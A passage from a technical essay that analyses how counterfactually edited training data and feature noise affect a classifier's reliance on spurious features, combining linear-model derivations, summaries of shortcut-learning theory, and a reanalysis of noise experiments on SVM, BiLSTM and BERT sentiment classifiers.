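In the edited examples, the causal feature x₁ has the same relation to the new label as it had to the old one, while the spurious feature x₂ relates to the new label with the opposite sign. In the combined set, x₂ has zero covariance with both y and x₁, so the weights are Cov(x₁,y)/Var(x₁) = 1/2 on x₁ and 0 on x₂, the same as in a fit without x₂. The same cancellation works with any number of features as long as the edit shifts all the causal ones. Any causal features the edit doesn't shift will look spurious too.

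The weights also depend on how far editors shift x₁. If they move it only halfway, to a mean of zero, the copies contain no words of judgement on average, and fitting the combined set gives weights of about 0.364 and −0.091. The spurious feature keeps a small weight with the wrong sign because it still correlates with x₁ among the originals.

### Revised examples on their own

Fitting the model to the edited copies alone gives weights of 1/3 and −1/3, so a classifier trained only on the copies learns that "horror" is a good sign. Editing reverses the spurious association in each copy, and only combining the copies with the originals removes it.

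This reversal appears in the language-inference data. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the label records whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For one part of the 2019 dataset, workers rewrote the premise to fit each of the other two labels and left the hypothesis unchanged. Kaushik and colleagues then trained a BiLSTM on only the hypotheses of 500,000 original pairs. It got 69.0 percent of original test pairs right but only 15.4 percent of pairs with revised premises, below the 34.6 percent it would have got by always choosing the most common label.

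This score can be estimated from the network's accuracy on the original pairs, which was 69.0 percent. When the network predicts a hypothesis's original label, it is wrong on both revised pairs, and when it predicts one of the other labels, it is right on one of the two. Its accuracy on revised premises should therefore be about (100 − 69.0)/2 = 15.5 percent. For a network trained on 8,300 original pairs, which scored 60.2 percent on originals, the same calculation gives 19.9 percent on revised premises. The observed figure was 20.5 percent.

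With three labels, the hypothesis has to appear once with each label to balance the data, so each original needs both rewritten premises.

### When only some reviews have an edited copy

Editing is expensive, so a training set may contain far more originals than copies. Neither paper works out this case, but the two-class model gives the answer directly. Suppose a random fraction p of the originals gets an edited twin. For every original, which contributes a covariance of C between x₂ and the label, there are p copies, each contributing −C. The average is

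C·(1−p)/(1+p),

and the covariance between the two features shrinks by the same factor. Writing k for (1−p)/(1+p), the weights in the example are

β₁ = (2−k²)/(4−k²),  β₂ = k/(4−k²).

At p = 0.5 the factor is one third, and the weights are about 0.486 and 0.086, so editing half the reviews removes about three quarters of the spurious weight. Editing a quarter of them halves the spurious weight, to 0.165. In a large sample, counting each copy 1/p times would restore the full cancellation without more editing.

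The 2019 experiments included one such mixture, 19,000 originals and the 1,707 revised reviews, for which p is about 0.09. The next table compares the SVM from Kaushik and colleagues with the two-class model. In the model, accuracy is Φ[(β₁+β₂)/√(β₁²+β₂²)] on originals and Φ[(β₁−β₂)/√(β₁²+β₂²)] on revised copies, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Training data | Model, originals | Model, revised | SVM, originals | SVM, revised |
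| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals only (1,707 for the SVM) | 92.1 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| Revised only | 50.0 | 92.1 | 58.3 | 91.2 |
| One revised copy per original | 84.1 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Revised copies for 9 percent of originals | 91.6 | 61.9 | 87.8 | 76.2 |

In both the model and the SVM, training on a small share of revised reviews greatly improves accuracy on revised test reviews and barely lowers it on originals. Compared with training on the 19,000 originals alone, adding the copies raised accuracy on revised reviews by 15.3 points for the SVM and 11.9 in the model.

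Some of the numbers are close partly by luck, though. In the model, the spurious feature is as informative as the causal one, and a classifier using only the spurious feature would be right 84.1 percent of the time. The unedited words in real reviews are much less informative, since an SVM trained on them alone was right only 57.8 percent of the time.

### What noise changes and what editing changes

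The Gaussian model with q shows how noise and editing combine. The table gives the mean squared error on data from the training source and on data where the association between genre and genre words has changed sign (c = −1). Training and test data have the same noise on x₁.

| Noise variance s | Weights, unedited | Weights, edited | Error, unedited, same association | Error, unedited, reversed | Error, edited, either |
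| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.625, 0.125 | 0.667, 0 | 0.625 | 0.813 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.455, 0.182 | 0.500, 0 | 0.909 | 1.306 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.250, 0.250 | 0.286, 0 | 1.250 | 2.000 | 1.429 |

Editing brings the spurious weight to zero in every row because it cancels the covariance between x₂ and the label, which does not depend on s. Noise determines how large the weight was before editing. On the reversed data, editing lowers the error by 0.15 without noise, 0.31 at s = 1 and 0.57 at s = 4.

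This model therefore predicts an improvement from edited data with or without observation noise, and the size of the improvement would be informative about the noise only if we already knew how closely reviewers' words follow their opinions. Experiments that add noise to the unmarked words have the same limitation. Under the first model, the added noise makes a classifier rely more on the marked words only if it was already receiving those words imperfectly, but under the second model this increase would occur even if it received them exactly.

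## Neural networks that rely on spurious features with and without noise

When the features cause the label and the causal feature contains no noise, a linear model fitted by least squares gives a spurious feature no weight. Researchers usually train text classifiers with a loss other than squared error, stop after a limited number of steps, and often use more weights than there are training examples. These differences can make a classifier rely on a spurious feature even if the causal feature is free of noise and determines the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists noise as one reason for such reliance, along with the simplicity of the spurious feature and a large number of weights. The theoretical work on these causes does not analyse counterfactual edits, so the effect of the edits in each model must be inferred.

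### Training that stops in finite time

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies a task that should be very easy, because the causal feature x₁ equals the label y, which is +1 or −1. The spurious feature x₂ equals y in a fraction p of the training examples and −y in the rest.

When p is 0.9, both variances and Cov(x₁,y) are 1, while Cov(x₂,y) and Cov(x₁,x₂) are 0.8. The numerator of the spurious weight is 1 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, so least squares gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0.

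Most classifiers instead minimise the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy. It depends on the margin, which is the label times the model's output, and it keeps falling as the margin grows without ever reaching zero. Nagarajan and colleagues mainly analyse the exponential loss, exp(−margin), which behaves similarly and is easier to handle. Gradient descent on this loss starts with both weights at zero and changes them in small steps, at the rates

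dw₁/dt = exp(−w₁)·[p·exp(−w₂) + (1−p)·exp(w₂)]

dw₂/dt = exp(−w₁)·[p·exp(−w₂) − (1−p)·exp(w₂)],

where t is the number of steps times the step size. At the start the rates are 1 and 2p − 1 = 0.8, so the spurious weight grows almost as fast as the causal one. Solving the equations for p = 0.9 gives the values in the table. The last column is for gradient descent on half the mean squared error, which starts at the same two rates.

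| Training time t | Causal weight w₁ | Spurious weight w₂ | w₂/w₁ | w₂/w₁ with squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |

The spurious weight stops growing at ½·ln[p/(1−p)], or 1.10, where the loss on the few examples that contradict it balances the loss on the many that agree with it. The causal weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of the training time t, so halving the ratio of the spurious weight to the causal weight requires roughly squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, and more slowly when p is larger. The ratio would reach zero with unlimited training. It reaches zero quickly under squared error,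 because the gradient of squared error does not fade as examples become correctly classified.

A ratio below 1 causes no mistakes as long as the two features have the same size. At t = 100, the classifier would mislabel a contradicting example only if its spurious feature were about four times as large as in training.

Nagarajan and colleagues also tested this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, one with an added mark that agreed with the label and one with a mark that disagreed. They then repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones 10 to 1. The repetition added no new images, so the 10-to-1 set had the same information about the causal features as the balanced set. Networks trained on the 10-to-1 set lost more accuracy than those trained on the balanced set when the mark changed in strength and direction at test time.

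### Exact edits and linear classifiers

The 1-to-1 set resembles CAD, except that editors change the causal feature and keep the spurious one. For linear classifiers, a short calculation shows what such edits should do. Let x₁ now stand for all the causal inputs and u for everything the editor leaves alone, with weights w and v. An original has the margin

y·(w·x₁ + v·u) = A + B, where A = y·w·x₁ and B = y·v·u.

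Suppose the edit replaces x₁ with −x₁, reverses the label and keeps u. The copy's margin is −y·(−w·x₁ + v·u) = A − B. For any convex loss ℓ, which includes the squared, logistic and exponential losses,

ℓ(A + B) + ℓ(A − B) ≥ 2·ℓ(A).

Setting v to zero therefore never raises the loss on a pair, and any penalty on large weights makes zero the best choice. Gradient descent that starts from v = 0 also stays there, because the gradients for v from the original and its copy cancel at every step. Complete edits thus remove reliance on the spurious feature at every training time in the table, without changing the causal feature's noise. If the noise differs between original and copy, the gradients still cancel on average, provided the noise is symmetric and unrelated to u.

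When only half of the originals have an edited copy, the share of agreeing examples falls from 0.9 to 0.95/1.5, or about 0.63. The spurious weight in the worked example then settles at 0.27 instead of 1.10.

A network is not linear in its inputs, so the argument does not fully apply. A pretrained network also starts with weights that may already respond to u, and real edits rarely reverse x₁ exactly.

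### Irrelevant features that fit the exceptions

A classifier can keep relying on a spurious feature even after very long training if it has another way to fit the examples that contradict that feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with 300 input features. One equals the label. Another is spurious, ten times as large as the first, and agrees with the label in 90 percent of the training examples. The other 298 are independent random numbers.

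They trained a linear classifier with the logistic loss on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the spurious input agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40 percent of the test examples. It got about 90 percent of the test examples right when the spurious input agreed with the label and about 30 percent when the two disagreed.

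This happens because, on data a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights, measured by their sum of squares, that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A weight of 1 on the causal input would be enough by itself, with a sum of squares of 1. Because the spurious input is ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it gives the agreeing examples the same margin with a sum of squares of 0.01. The classifier still has to fit the 100 or so exceptions, which it can do using the random inputs. Each example has its own combination of random values, so weights built from the exceptions' combinations raise their margins. This increase is proportional to the number of random inputs, while the disturbance to the other examples grows only with the square root of that number.

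Puli and colleagues prove that the spurious input contributes more than the causal one if the exceptions are few enough and the spurious input is large enough. This can happen even with fewer weights than examples.

On the same 1,000 examples, least squares would put a weight of 1 on the causal input and 0 on all the others, because only this solution fits every label exactly. Neither the noise in the random inputs nor the size of the spurious input changes this. Puli and colleagues prove more generally that any linear classifier that gives all the training examples the same margin must use the causal input alone. Their losses, designed to penalise margins above a threshold, reduced reliance on spurious features in image and language tasks without any edited data.

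Nagarajan and colleagues found a related effect in images of handwritten digits. The weights needed to separate the two classes by their causal features grow with the number of examples, so the few exceptions need much smaller weights than the whole dataset. Let κ be the size of the weights that fit the exceptions divided by the size of those that fit everything, using causal features only. For a spurious feature of size 1, the max-margin classifier's spurious weight lies, roughly, between

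1 − 2√κ and 1/κ − 1.

At κ = 0.04, the weight on the spurious feature is at least 0.6, so reversing that feature lowers a margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to make a margin of 1 negative. At κ = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

A classifier could fit exceptions using many of the inputs in reviews, such as the names of actors and characters that occur in only one or two of them. In CAD, these names also appear in the edited copy, with the opposite label. They belong to u in the calculation for exact edits, so they should get no weight, and the classifier could no longer use them to fit an exception such as a positive horror review. Editing would then reduce memorisation as well as reliance on the spurious feature.

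### When noise forces a model to memorise

Noise in the causal feature matters when the model must memorise the examples it cannot fit with that feature. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), the causal feature is the label plus Gaussian noise. The spurious feature is a second attribute plus Gaussian noise, and that attribute agrees with the label in most training examples. The model is overparameterised, meaning it has more weights than it needs to fit every training example, and it has many irrelevant inputs it can use for memorising.

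Such a model can rely on the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions, or rely on the causal feature and memorise the examples that noise has pushed to the wrong side of the boundary. As in the previous case, training favours the solution with smaller weights, which is the one that memorises fewer examples. Suppose there are 3,000 examples, 300 of them exceptions, and the spurious feature has no noise. If the causal feature's noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 16 percent of the examples, or 476, are on the wrong side, so relying on the spurious feature requires less memorising. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only 68 are on the wrong side, and the causal feature requires less. These counts are rough because examples close to the boundary need some memorising too.

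Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for an extreme case in which the label agrees with the spurious attribute in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples. They group the examples by their combination of label and attribute. Under further conditions on the noise, a sufficiently overparameterised model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. In a comparable case, a model without the irrelevant inputs misclassifies less than a quarter of its worst group if training gives the groups equal total weight.

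The simulations were less extreme. The spurious feature matched the label in 90 percent of examples, and the noise in the causal feature had 100 times the variance of the noise in the spurious feature. The error in the worst group was 28.5 percent for the best small model and about 55 percent for the largest model. Adding weights increased this error only when the causal noise was at least about as large as the spurious noise and the groups were unequal in size. With equal groups, the large models did better than all the small ones.

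In this model, then, the relative noise levels of the two features determine which one the classifier relies on, but the features have the same average size. Puli and colleagues trained a classifier that relied on a spurious feature even though the causal one had no noise, because the spurious feature was ten times as large.

The result also limits what a small number of edits can do. For least squares, counting each edited copy several times makes up for having few of them. An overparameterised classifier trained to the limit ignores such counting, because the max-margin solution depends on which examples are present and not on how often they appear. (Repeated examples do matter when training stops earlier, as in the 10-to-1 experiment.)

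Sagawa and colleagues saw this difference in celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and most blond people were women. Large networks trained with more weight on the rare groups had a worst-group error above 60 percent. Discarding examples until the groups were equal in size lowered the error to 15.1 percent, although only 3.4 percent of the data remained. Edits also equalise the groups, but by adding examples, so they should help at least as much if they are accurate.

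### Comparing the two kinds of noise

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) explicitly compare noise levels in *Freeze then Train*. In their model, the causal features produce the label with random error of variance C, and the label produces the spurious features with random error of variance S. The fit with the lowest training error gives the causal features S/(C+S) of their full weight and the spurious features C/(C+S) of theirs. These shares are equal when C = S, and the spurious features get no weight when C = 0.

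The error C is in the label, whereas the noise explanation concerns error in the model's input. In the first linear model, label error had no effect on the spurious weight because the genre words came from the budget. Here the spurious features come from the label itself, so they carry information about its error. The comparison still holds with observation noise, however. If the causal feature equals the label but is observed with noise of variance s, and the spurious feature is the label plus noise of variance t, least squares gives causal and spurious weights in the ratio t to s, so the noisier feature again gets the smaller weight.

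Ye and colleagues mainly study which features a two-layer linear network learns. They retrain its last layer on data where the spurious features no longer predict anything, and compare its error with the lowest possible error. If C is a quarter of S, the error after long training is at most 25 percent above the minimum. If C is four times S, the error can be three times the minimum or more. Their experiments on images agree in direction, since training a pretrained network improved the features when the causal noise was smaller than the spurious noise and worsened them when it was larger. This threshold applies after retraining, but before retraining the network relies partly on spurious features whenever C is above zero.

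Ye and colleagues assume unlimited data and very long training. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, study early training in a two-layer nonlinear network. Each input is the sum of a causal vector, a spurious vector and noise. They find two phases.

In the first, each vector's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared length times a measure of its association with the label. For the causal vector, this measure is the share of examples in the class. For the spurious vector, it is the share of all examples that have the vector and belong to the class, minus the share that have it and belong to the other class. Suppose each class makes up half the data, and 45 percent of all examples have the spurious vector and one label, while 5 percent have it and the other label. The causal and spurious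 contributions then grow in the ratio 0.5 to 0.4 if the vectors are equally long, and 0.5 to 1.6 if the spurious one is twice as long. Noise does not appear in these leading terms.

It appears in the second phase, through the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise along a vector divided by the vector's length. If the examples that contradict the spurious feature are a vanishing share of the data, the causal vector's contribution in the majority group is at most about

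√2 × (spurious noise-to-signal ratio) / (causal noise-to-signal ratio).

When the ratios are 0.1 and 1, the limit is 0.14, which is small for a network whose output should be 1 or −1. The network can therefore almost ignore the causal feature in those examples, even when that feature is the better predictor over the whole dataset. When the ratios are equal, the limit is 1.41, which is too large to be informative.

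The ratio combines noise with length, so this result supports the role of noise less strongly than it seems to. Doubling the length of the spurious vector halves the limit, just as halving its noise would. We therefore cannot tell from the result whether a network relies on "horror" because its reading of the reviewer's judgement is noisy or because genre has a large effect on its input.

Complete edits should stop the process in the first phase. Each edited copy has the same spurious vector as its original but the opposite label, so the difference between the two shares is zero and the spurious contribution should not start to grow. The bound for the second phase would no longer apply, since half the examples would contradict any association between the spurious vector and a label.

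### Penalties and limited data

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) keep the causal feature free of noise and study how penalizing large weights affects reliance on the spurious feature. Both features have many coordinates, and only the causal ones affect the label, which also has some random error. To measure reliance, they replace an example's causal part with that of an unrelated example and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Any positive covariance must come from the spurious part.

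Without a penalty, and with more examples than weights, the expected covariance is zero. A penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights makes the model rely on the spurious feature. In the limit of many coordinates, the covariance equals that of a fit to unlimited data with a larger penalty τ, which depends on λ and on the number of examples per coordinate. Suppose every coordinate has variance 1 and each causal coordinate has a correlation of 0.8 with one spurious coordinate. Their formula then becomes

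reliance = 0.64·τ / [(1+τ)² − 0.64].

The reliance rises from 0 at τ = 0 to 0.2 at τ = 0.6 and then falls, because a very large penalty shrinks all the weights. With λ = 0.1 and four examples per causal coordinate, τ is about 0.16 and the reliance is 0.14. With forty examples per coordinate, τ is 0.104 and the reliance is 0.115. With unlimited data, τ would be 0.1 and the reliance would be 0.112.

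Of these analyses, this one comes closest to formalizing the analogy Kaushik and colleagues draw between a limited sample and observation noise. A penalty acts like noise in all the features, and a smaller sample makes that equivalent noise larger. But most of the reliance on spurious features in the example comes from the penalty itself and would remain with unlimited data. Bombari and Mondelli also show that, in a simple nonlinear model, the number of weights affects this reliance by changing the effective penalty.

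They also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on data from the training source lies in a range where the reliance is positive and still rising. A researcher who chooses the penalty by in-domain accuracy will therefore accept some reliance on spurious features. Edited data should remove this conflict, because the formula gives zero reliance for every τ when the two kinds of feature are uncorrelated. It would also remove the gain in in-domain accuracy that came from the correlation.

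### Features that are easier to learn

A network can also rely on a feature because it is easy to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They vary availability mostly by making one feature larger than the other in the input.

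In one setting, the causal feature alone gives the right label 90 percent of the time and the spurious one 85 percent. The causal feature has a mean of about 1.28 and the spurious one about 1.04, both with noise of variance 1, so the causal feature has the lower noise-to-signal ratio, 0.78 against 0.96. Within each class, their correlation is 0.6. The best possible classifier gives the causal feature about 2.5 times the weight of the spurious one. When the spurious feature was 64 times as large, networks relied on it more than this classifier does. With a large enough difference in size, they could rely on it more than on the causal feature. The bias grew with the number of layers and was stronger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. In image experiments, a network relied more on the colour of a large object than on that of a small one, even when the small object's colour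 was the better predictor.

The linear models here were nearly unbiased, which seems to conflict with the experiment by Puli and colleagues, where a linear classifier failed even though the difference in size was only tenfold. The difference in data probably explains this. Here the two classes overlap and there are no irrelevant inputs that a model could use to memorise examples, so the logistic loss has a single best solution that does not depend on the scale of the features. In the other experiment the classes were separable, and training favoured small weights.

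Availability also depends on whether a feature requires a combination of inputs. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), the label is +1 when two causal inputs differ and −1 when they are the same (XOR). Negation is a rough equivalent in text, since "not" and "good" may each be weak evidence of a review's sentiment, while "not good" is strong evidence. The causal inputs and the label have no noise. A third, spurious input agrees with the label in most examples.

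The product of each causal input with the label averages zero, so neither input gives a linear signal at the start of training. If the spurious input agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, its product with the label averages 0.8. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, with a fresh random batch of examples at each step, learns the spurious input first and exponentially fast. The network then gets most examples right, so the loss provides little signal for learning the XOR rule. Accuracy on examples where the spurious input disagrees with the label tends to zero as the number of inputs grows, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn XOR without a spurious input.

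The full proof requires the contradicting examples to be a vanishing share of the data. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the rule but also keeps the spurious feature.

Least squares on the three separate inputs would give the spurious one a nonzero weight here, because no linear fit to the causal inputs can express the rule. If the product of the two causal inputs were also an input, the spurious one would get zero weight. One could call a network's failure to form that product a kind of noise, as Kaushik and colleagues do with imperfect representations. But in the noise explanation the imperfection leads to reliance on the spurious feature, whereas in this model the spurious feature helps to cause the imperfection by suppressing the learning of the rule.

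Noise in the input can still increase reliance on spurious features. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured handwritten digits, with colour as the spurious feature. On clean images, the networks learned colour first but later relied mainly on the digit. Adding Gaussian noise to the images increased their reliance on colour. The noise affected the whole image, so it must have impaired recognition of the digit more than recognition of the colour, perhaps because a network can average colour over many pixels.

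Smaller batches reduced the reliance on the spurious feature. Li and colleagues offer a proof that training on all the data at once favours the spurious feature, while training on small batches favours the causal one, but they assume that the network already has separate parts for each. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not assume this, and in their model training in batches also favours the spurious feature, although the batches are large and the spurious association is nearly perfect.

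What edits should achieve depends on the order of cause and effect. In the linear models, editing removes the spurious weight and leaves the causal feature as noisy as before. In the XOR model, complete edits would make the spurious input agree with the label exactly half the time. Earlier work showed that a network can learn the rule in that case, at least from independent examples, so editing should also help the network extract the causal feature.

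Researchers could check this by training one network on CAD and another on the same number of original reviews, then fitting the regression that would measure the noise, which predicts readers' ratings, to each network. If the regression predicts the ratings of new reviews equally well for both networks, the noise probably does not depend on the spurious feature, as the noise explanation assumes. If it predicts them better for the network trained on CAD, part of what looked like noise may have come from reliance on the spurious feature. However, edited reviews also have more varied words of judgement, so the comparison would need a third network, trained on original reviews chosen to have no association between genre and sentiment.

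## Adding noise to movie reviews

Kaushik and colleagues tested the noise explanation indirectly, by adding noise to the training reviews and checking whether accuracy changed as the linear models predict.

### The test and its two predictions

Kaushik and colleagues started with the 1,707 original film reviews that workers had edited. The marked words in a review are those the worker changed to reverse its verdict, and the rest are unmarked. The researchers replaced a percentage of the marked words with random words from the vocabulary, trained a classifier on the result and tested it on intact text. They raised the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, repeated the process five times, and then did the same with the unmarked words. The training set contained no revised reviews, so the workers' edits only determined which words to replace.

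In the linear models, this adds noise to x₁ or x₂ during training but not at test. Kaushik and colleagues predict only the direction of the effect, but its size can be calculated from the model in which the label causes the features, with every coefficient and variance set to 1. The table gives the percentage of labels predicted correctly when one feature becomes pure noise in training.

| Training data | Originals | Revised copies | Source where genre and opinion are unrelated |
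| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 81.1 | 78.1 | 79.5 |
| x₁ (marked words) all noise | 63.4 | 36.6 | 50.0 |
| x₂ (unmarked words) all noise | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 |

Kaushik and colleagues make two predictions about adding noise to unmarked words. In the introduction, they expect it to improve performance out of domain, meaning that a classifier trained on reviews with noisy unmarked words does better on other sources than one trained on the intact reviews (the strong prediction). Elsewhere they expect only "comparatively better" performance, meaning that noise in unmarked words does less harm out of domain than noise in marked words (the weak prediction).

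The weak prediction could easily come true for reasons unrelated to spurious features. Editors mark the words that decide the label, so destroying those words should hurt any reasonably good classifier, including one that never used "horror". The strong prediction is harder to meet, because replacing words can raise accuracy on other sources only if the classifier was using some of those words in a way that fails there, or if random words help training for some other reason, which turns out to matter for BERT.

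### The SVM

| Test data | No noise | Marked, 50% | Marked, 100% | Unmarked, 50% | Unmarked, 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original film reviews | 87.8 | 84.5 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| Revised film reviews | 51.8 | 33.5 | 17.1 | 63.7 | 74.3 |
| Amazon | 73.2 | 63.7 | 46.5 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| Twitter | 62.5 | 58.3 | 50.1 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| Yelp | 79.9 | 71.4 | 51.5 | 84.1 | 81.4 |

The strong prediction holds for the SVM. At all ten noise levels, noise in the unmarked words raised its accuracy on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, and noise in the marked words lowered it. Replacing half of the unmarked words raised accuracy by 3.4, 3.1 and 4.2 points. Training on counterfactually augmented data had raised it by 4.8, 3.7 and 3.7 points compared with training on the same number of original reviews. Random words helped the SVM about as much as edited copies did, but someone still had to edit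 the reviews to identify which words to leave unchanged.

The 17.1 percent accuracy on revised reviews is far below chance because editing reverses the association between unmarked words and the label. A classifier that uses only unmarked words gets exactly one review right in each pair of original and revised copy, so its accuracies on originals and copies must add up to 100. With all marked words replaced, the sum is 93.8 for the SVM (139.6 without noise), 100.8 for BERT and 93.5 for the BiLSTM. With that noise, all three classifiers apparently made almost no use of the words that editors change.

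Partial noise has a similar effect. Replacing half of the marked words lowered the SVM's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on original reviews and 18.3 on revised ones. Someone who tested only on reviews from the training source would hardly notice that the classifier now depended more on the unmarked words. The noise explanation describes this shift, but the accuracies reflect only the ratio of the two weights, so they can't show whether the weight on unmarked words rose or the weight on marked words fell.

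The SVM trained without usable marked words classified 76.7 percent of original film reviews correctly, but scored only between 46.5 and 51.5 percent on the three other sources, about what guessing would give on these balanced test sets. So the unmarked words predict sentiment in film reviews through associations that mostly fail on products, tweets and restaurants. Under the linear model, accuracy is 50 percent on a source where genre and opinion are unrelated.

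However, the 76.7 is hard to reconcile with an earlier result. When Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages in 2019, the SVM scored 57.8 and BERT 49.2. In the later experiment, which replaced the marked words with random ones, BERT scored 69.0. A random word gives no more information about the label than a gap does, so the two experiments should roughly agree. Perhaps the deletions removed longer passages while the later experiment replaced only single words, but this is a guess.

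Without noise, the SVM scores 87.8 percent on original film reviews here but 80.0 percent in another table of the same paper, where it was trained on the same 1,700 reviews. All 44 of the SVM's scores on original and revised film reviews in the noise experiment correspond to whole numbers of reviews out of 245, the size of the validation set. Neither 87.8 nor 17.1 percent corresponds to a whole number out of 488, the size of the test set. The scores therefore probably come from single runs on the validation reviews, which Kaushik and colleagues also used to choose the SVM's settings, and not from averages over five runs on the test reviews. With 245 reviews, an accuracy near 80 percent has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The fall from 51.8 to 17.1 is much too large to be chance, but the difference between 76.7 and 78.0 on originals is too small to be meaningful.

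Even a clear result for the SVM would not explain why it used the unmarked words, because replacing them with random words makes them useless whatever the reason was. Kaushik and colleagues propose the experiment for a different purpose, as a speculative test of whether a method for picking out important words has found the causal ones.

### BERT and the BiLSTM

BERT does not fit the strong prediction when all the unmarked words are random.

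| Test data | No noise | Marked, 10% | Marked, 100% | Unmarked, 10% | Unmarked, 30% | Unmarked, 50% | Unmarked, 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original film reviews | 87.4 | 87.4 | 69.0 | 88.2 | 86.9 | 85.8 | 71.3 |
| Revised film reviews | 82.2 | 78.1 | 31.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.8 | 81.0 |
| Amazon | 76.2 | 75.5 | 56.1 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 71.7 | 61.8 |
| Twitter | 76.4 | 69.7 | 52.6 | 74.6 | 75.8 | 62.1 | 58.7 |
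| Yelp | 83.7 | 82.5 | 52.3 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 70.1 |

Full noise in the unmarked words lowered BERT's accuracy by 14.4 points on Amazon, 17.7 on Twitter and 13.6 on Yelp. These losses are about as large as the 16.1-point loss on original film reviews. The weak prediction still holds, because full noise in the marked words lowered accuracy more, by 20.1 points on Amazon, 23.8 on Twitter and 31.4 on Yelp.

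BERT probably had little to gain from noise in the unmarked words, since its score on revised reviews without noise suggests that it depended little on those words. That would explain a gain near zero, but not a loss of 14 points. BERT was more accurate than the SVM on all three outside sources without noise, but after full noise in the unmarked words it was less accurate by 15.1 points on Amazon, 7.7 on Twitter and 11.3 on Yelp.

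One likely reason is that the SVM ignores word order, while BERT reads each word in context. To the SVM, "awful" is the same evidence in a string of random words as in a sentence. But when every unmarked word is random, BERT trains on sentiment words scattered through meaningless strings and then has to classify ordinary prose.

The BiLSTM also reads words in order, and it gained from the same treatment on Amazon (65.4 to 68.4) and Yelp (71.2 to 75.4), though not on Twitter (59.3 to 58.0). Unlike BERT, it starts with random word representations, so training on meaningless strings can't damage anything it learned beforehand. This may explain why the two models responded differently, but Kaushik and colleagues did not test it.

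*Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, provides some evidence that BERT can do without unmarked words. It used film reviews in which annotators had highlighted the passages that support the label. One of its methods trains an extractor to find such passages and then trains a separate classifier on the extracted words alone. At test time, the classifier again receives only the words the extractor selects. Compared with ordinary training, this method raised BERT's score from 78.1 to 92.3 on Amazon and from 86.8 to 91.6 on Yelp. It lowered the score by about two points on Twitter and on SST-2, where the texts are short and there is less to cut.

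In the linear model, removing x₂ has the same effect as adding overwhelming noise to it. For BERT, the effects seem to differ greatly, so its drops in performance under full noise are weak evidence against the idea that unmarked words are mostly spurious. The drops do show that random replacement is a poor way to test this idea on a pretrained network.

### Words picked by attention and saliency

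Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment with words that automatic methods had picked, to test whether noise in any set of important-looking words would produce the same results as noise in the words the editors had marked. The first method picked words with high attention weights, which the BiLSTM uses to combine the words of a review into a single representation. The second used saliency scores, which estimate from gradients how strongly each word influences a classifier's output.

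The table compares the methods at full noise. Each entry is the accuracy after replacing every unpicked word minus the accuracy after replacing every picked word. For the weak prediction to hold, this difference must be positive on all three outside sources.

| Test data | SVM, editors | SVM, attention | SVM, saliency | BERT, editors | BERT, attention | BERT, saliency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
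| Original film reviews | 1.3 | −6.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | −23.1 | −28.5 |
| Revised film reviews | 57.2 | 10.3 | 21.0 | 49.2 | −21.9 | −20.4 |
| Amazon | 30.4 | −2.5 | 1.9 | 5.7 | −26.7 | −22.2 |
| Twitter | 16.3 | −0.2 | 5.7 | 6.1 | −27.0 | −15.6 |
| Yelp | 29.9 | −1.5 | 6.4 | 17.8 | −11.4 | −29.6 |

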